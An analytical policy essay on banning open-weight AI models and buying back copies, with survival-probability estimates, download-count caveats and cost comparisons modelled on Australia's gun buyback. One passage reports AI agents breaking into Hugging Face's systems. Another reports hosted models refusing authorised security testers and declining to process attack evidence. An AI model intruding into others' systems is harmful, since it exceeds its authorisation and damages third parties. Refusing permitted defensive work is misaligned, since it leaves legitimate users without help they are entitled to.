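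An analyst quoted in CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* thought in July that American punishment of Chinese AI companies might also provoke enough retaliation to end the talks. Beijing was considering restricting foreigners' access to Chinese models as one form of retaliation. That would do more to cut off the supply of new open models than any American ban, because the Chinese government can enforce its orders on the developers.

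If China did not join, a ban would mainly change what people can do inside the countries that adopt it. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that a ban would not reduce the threat of cyberattacks at all, since people elsewhere could still get the model. That goes too far, because some attackers live in the countries with the ban or rent servers there. But a cyberattacker can strike an American hospital from another country, while a gunman has to be nearby.

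### What lawful users would lose

Defenders of open models say a ban would hurt many people, and many of these defenders put price first. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 per cent of customers, a difference of one or two per cent in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times as much. In July, nearly 200 start-ups told the Trump administration in a letter that blocking Chinese open models would raise their costs and entrench a few large American providers.

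Mishcon de Reya stresses uses that a hosted model can't easily take over. Lawyers may have privileged documents that must not leave their own computers. Researchers need a model that stays the same so that others can repeat their work. Hosted models regularly refuse to help security testers whom companies hire to attack their systems, even when the testers have written permission.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company used GLM-5.2 in its defence because leading American hosted models refused to process the evidence of the attack. A ban on GLM-5.2 would have hurt Hugging Face without affecting the attacker. Open Source Defense argues more generally that the good uses of a widely held technology will counter the bad ones. That may hold for software, where defenders can find and fix the same flaws that attackers exploit. It is much less convincing for biological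 weapons, because asking a model a question may take minutes while developing a vaccine takes months.

Many of the companies that oppose restrictions have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Meta publishes open models of its own. But Amodei, whose company sells closed models, partly agrees with them and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports.

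These losses are a strong argument against banning all open models, which hardly anyone in this debate is asking for. Banning a single model would cause smaller losses because most lawful users could switch to another, but so could most criminals. If GLM-5.2 is good enough to replace K3 in a law office, it is probably good enough to write a fraudulent email. A ban does more good than harm only when the substitutes can do the lawful work but lack the ability that made the banned model dangerous. That could be true of a model with unusual knowledge of pathogens, for example, but it is much harder to imagine for one that is just very good at writing code.

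## Estimating the reach and cost of a model buyback

Before banning a model and paying people to delete it, a government would want to know how many copies were likely to survive and what the programme would cost. Nobody has run such a programme, so any estimate depends mostly on assumptions, but even a rough estimate shows which facts affect the result most.

### The chance that no copy survives

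If *N* holders have the model and each has a probability *d* of deleting every copy it owns, then on average *N*(1 − *d*) holders will still have the model afterwards. If the holders decide independently, the probability that none still has it is *d*<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Case | Holders (assumed) | Chance that each deletes | Holders left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known partners | 50 | 99% (assumed) | 0.5 | about 61% |
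| Wider release | 10,000 | 99.9% (assumed) | 10 | about 0.005% |
| Popular model | 1,000,000 | 43% (Australia's estimated coverage) | 570,000 | effectively zero |

With fifty known partners, the government has better than even odds of removing the model completely. In the wider release, each holder is a tenth as likely to fail, but there are 200 times as many holders, so the odds against complete removal are about 22,000 to one. Even odds with 10,000 holders would require each holder's chance of failing to be about one in 14,400.

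No realistic return rate would give a buyback much chance of removing every copy of the popular model. At a 43 per cent return rate, the chance that even ten holders would all give up their copies is about one in 4,600. Police estimated that Tasmania's gun owners handed in 90 per cent of their banned guns. If a million holders of the model complied at that rate, 100,000 would still have it.

Even a 99 per cent chance that a partner deletes the model completely is a demanding assumption, because the partner has to find every copy on its servers, laptops and backups. Suppose each partner has twenty copies and a one in 1,000 chance of overlooking any given copy. Each partner then has a 98 per cent chance of deleting them all, and the chance that all fifty partners do so falls from 61 to 37 per cent.

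### Counting the holders

The government may know *N* for a limited release, but not for a public one. The obvious place to look is the download counter on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 152.4 million downloads of Meta's small chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 23 May 2026, 24.8 million of DeepSeek-R1 and 11.7 million of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but these can't be numbers of people.

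Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain files in a model's folder. By default, these are small settings files such as config.json, so a program can add to the count without fetching the weights. Even a request for information about the file, without its contents, counts. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user, so a company's test software can add 1,000 downloads a day by requesting the settings file 1,000 times.

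Download counts can greatly overstate the number of copies people hold, as the figures for Llama 3.1 405B suggest. Lambert and Brand report 20.6 million downloads of the base version. If each had been a full copy, together they would fill almost 17 million one-terabyte drives, and each owner would need about $200,000 of processors to run the model. The instruction-following version, which most people would presumably prefer, had only 3.9 million downloads. Automated requests probably explain much of the difference.

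The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that helps software compare pieces of text, is an even more extreme case. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or more than 7 million a day. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that outdated software keeps loading old models that hardly anyone uses. They corrected for some of this by counting at most one download per user per day. This measures activity much better, but someone who fetches the same model every day for a month still counts thirty times.

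The counter also misses copies made after a download. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and then use its own copy throughout a large deployment. It also excludes downloads from other sites, which keep their own counts. Alibaba's Qwen family had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and more than 3 billion across all platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The share from other sites is uncertain because the two totals may cover different periods. CCPIT describes the 3 billion as cumulative, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes it as six months' downloads.

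Derivatives usually have separate download counters too. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Other people make nearly all the compressed copies. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to one popular compressed format. A recall that worked from the developer's own download records would miss almost everyone who got the model through someone else's derivative.

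Scanning the internet for machines that run open models gives a more direct count. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. But a scan can't detect a laptop behind a home router or a server inside a company's network, so 175,000 is a minimum for the number of machines running any open model.

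The best available records are the detailed access logs that Hugging Face sells to some publishers. These logs replace each user's identity or internet address with a code that the publisher can't reverse. Counting the different codes might improve a developer's estimate of how many people hold the model, but the developer couldn't use the codes to contact them.

The figure of one million holders for the popular model is therefore only a guess. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one holder for every 150 downloads would give about a million holders, one for every 15 would give ten million, and one for every 1,500 would give 100,000. Across this hundredfold range, the cost of a flat payment varies greatly, but the chance of removing every copy stays effectively zero.

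### What partial coverage achieves

Australia may have collected only 43 per cent of its banned guns, but an owner who surrendered a gun could not replace it by copying a neighbour's. If one person keeps a model and posts the file where others can find it, everyone who deleted it can download it again. A government could therefore get 43 per cent of copies deleted and find a month later that just as many people had the model as before.

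Not every holder who keeps the model will post it publicly. Let *s* be the chance that one does. The chance that nobody posts it is [1 − *s*(1 − *d*)]<sup>*N*</sup>, which equals *d*<sup>*N*</sup> if *s* = 1. In the wider release, ten holders keep the model on average. If each has a 5 per cent chance of posting it, the chance that it stays off public sites is about 61 per cent, compared with a 0.005 per cent chance that no copy survives. A buyback is therefore much more likely to achieve its aim if the government can accept a few private copies.

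The recall of the popular model would still fail. Even if only one in 100,000 of its 570,000 remaining holders were willing to post it, there would be between five and six such people on average, and about a 99.7 per cent chance of at least one.

Even if a public copy remains, use may not fully recover, because most people would have to rent servers to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Suppose 10,000 people use such a model, 1,000 on their own machines and 9,000 on rented ones. If 43 per cent delete it, and controls on cloud companies stop 80 per cent of the remaining renters, 1,596 people can still use it. All these figures are assumptions. Use has fallen by 84 per cent, even though 57 per cent of the users still have the file. But the cloud controls alone would have reduced use by 72 per cent, so paying for deletion adds only 12 percentage points.

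This approach would be much less useful for small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and many run on personal computers. Some of their use is still easy to find. A persistent group of 23,000 machines, about 13 per cent of those SentinelLABS found, produced most of the activity in its scans. Shutting down the busiest machines, as the Cobalt Strike campaign did, might reduce use more than collecting the same number of copies from people who rarely open them.

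A buyback could also target compressed versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds that developers build applications mainly from models that someone has already compressed and made easy to install, so removing those versions quickly might slow adoption. However, the paper also reports that others repackage each original model it studied 2.4 times on average, across separate accounts and sites, so taking down one page leaves the rest available.

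### When holders do not decide independently

The formula assumes that each holder decides independently, but employees follow company policy and companies read the same legal advice. Suppose the 10,000 holders in the wider release belong to 100 companies, with 100 holders in each, and each company decides for all its holders. If each company has a 99.9 per cent chance of complying, the chance of complete removal rises from 0.005 per cent to about 90 per cent. The average number of remaining holders is still ten, because each company that refuses leaves 100 holders.

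A court challenge could affect all holders together. Suppose a challenge has a 5 per cent chance of occurring and would make the fifty partners doubt that the ban will last, as Canada's repeated extensions may have done for gun owners. Each partner has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting the model without a challenge and an 81.9 per cent chance with one. Each partner's overall chance of deleting it is still 99 per cent, but the chance that all fifty do so is about 90 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if they acted independently. If the challenge does come, about nine partners would be expected to keep the model. A shared influence like this makes complete removal more likely, but leaves more copies in place when removal fails.

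Permanent differences between holders instead lower the chance of complete removal for a given average compliance rate. If forty-nine partners are certain to delete the model and the fiftieth is as likely to refuse as to agree, average compliance is again 99 per cent, but the chance of complete removal is only 50 per cent. If ten of the 10,000 holders are determined to preserve the model, like the volunteers who archived Civitai's files, complete removal is impossible even with 99.9 per cent compliance.

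The formula therefore probably underestimates a buyback's reach when the model was released to a few companies with similar lawyers and contracts. It probably overestimates the reach after a public release, because some of the people who get the model will almost certainly never give it up. Raising the payment for everyone would be wasteful in either case. If one company is reluctant, the government should find out what it needs.

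### Three ways to pay

Suppose 100,000 of the popular model's million holders live in the country running the buyback, and 43 per cent of them delete it. That would be 43,000 people, or 4.3 per cent of holders worldwide. The cost depends on whom the government pays.

Each holder who deletes the model would receive a flat payment. Australia paid owners an average of A$475 a gun, and the Australian National Audit Office's figures imply another A$89 a gun for running the state schemes. This estimate assumes that checking each claim costs A$50 and that one false claim succeeds for every genuine one. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so a payment of the same real value would now be about twice as high.

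**Reimbursing switching costs** would limit payment to registered businesses. The estimate assumes that 2,000 of them have built products on the model, that each spends A$120,000 on moving to another, and that the state covers three-quarters of that. It also assumes that administration and an audit cost A$10,000 per business, and that inflated bills add 10 per cent to what the state pays.

**A single payment to the developer** has no obvious price. This estimate uses assumed figures of A$100 million for the developer to withdraw the model and publish a safer replacement, and A$3 million for lawyers and auditors.

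| Payment rule | Genuine claims | Administration and checks | False or inflated claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment per holder | A$20.4m | A$6.0m | A$26.4m | A$52.8m |
| Switching costs for businesses | A$180m | A$20m | A$18m | A$218m |
| One payment to the developer | A$100m | A$3m | none | A$103m |

The total cost of the flat payment depends almost entirely on the number of false claims, although it looks like the cheapest option. With a million false claims, it would cost about A$640 million, more than Australia spent on its whole gun buyback, without adjusting for inflation. If officials spent A$200 instead of A$50 on each check and caught four-fifths of the false claims, the cost would fall to about A$417 million. They would still have to process every claim, including the ones they rejected.

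Australia's experience is a warning about such claims, but it doesn't provide a rate for the calculation. In June 1996, before most states had begun, the Australian Capital Territory told the federal office to make clear in its guidelines that compensation covered illegally held guns as well as legal ones. The office didn't change the guidelines, and the confusion over machine guns and cannon followed. In Victoria, parts and accessories made up about 5 per cent of compensation. Claims for derivatives could similarly add to the cost of a model buyback.

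For businesses, the cost of moving affects the total most. If moving cost A$10,000, the total would be A$36.5 million, more than half of it for audits and administration. If it cost A$400,000, the total would be A$680 million. The number of businesses matters just as much in principle, but the state could at least check who they were.

There is little evidence on what moving to another model would cost. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) cites economic research that found switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. A business forced to switch from an open model to a closed one might therefore pay more than three times as much. Ramaswamy and Perault were writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the average is a poor guide to what any particular business would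 pay. A company that can move to another open model may see no increase, so this cost would arise mainly if the government also banned all the good open substitutes.

The developer's payment depends on bargaining. The developer could ask for more if it expected to earn more from the model, or if the government seemed desperate. The same A$103 million would achieve far more if paid before release, when the payment might keep the weights inside the company, than if paid afterwards.

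On these assumptions, the flat payment costs about A$1,230 for each person who deletes the model, and the state must trust their claim to have deleted it. Reimbursement costs A$109,000 per business but includes an audit. Reimbursing the fifty known partners would cost about A$5.5 million and have a reasonable chance of completely removing the model they hold. None of the three rules would completely remove the popular model, because 900,000 of its holders live abroad.

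### Ranking the cases

A hosted model is the easiest to remove, because the state has to deal with only one company. Any payment would compensate customers for their losses. The remaining risk is that someone has stolen the weights or an employee has taken them home.

A licensed tool that needs its supplier's server is almost as easy to recall, provided the server does essential work. If the server only checks that a customer has paid, someone can remove the check and share the program, which makes the tool as hard to recall as ordinary downloaded software.

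A limited release to known partners is harder to recall, because each partner has a complete copy. But the government knows whom to contact, contracts can require deletion, and auditors can look for forgotten backups. Payment is most likely to be useful here, especially if a partner would otherwise delay because moving to another model is expensive. The estimate of 61 per cent assumes that no partner has already leaked the model.

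A leaked model may be recoverable for only hours. Lambert and Brand's figures for public releases give a rough idea of how fast copies spread. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 25,000 downloads in its first week. If these had been spread evenly, and one in ten had produced a new holder, there would have been about 15 holders after an hour, 360 after a day and 2,500 after a week. If each holder were 99 per cent likely to delete the file, the chance of complete removal would have fallen from 86 per cent after an hour to 3 per cent after a day and almost zero after a week. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads in its first week, and on the same assumptions the chance would have fallen to 8 per cent within an hour.

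A leak could spread more slowly at first, since few people know about it, or faster if it starts on a popular message board. Compliance among people who seek out leaked weights is also unlikely to reach 99 per cent. A public offer of payment would make the leak worse by publicising it. The government would do better to remove the first links, contact the few downloaders it could identify and leave any discussion of money until later.

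The last case is a widely copied open-weight model. The government can't count the holders, most of them live abroad, and some would refuse to give up their copies at any price. It can pay businesses to stop using the model and make the remaining copies harder to run, but it should not budget for recovering every copy.
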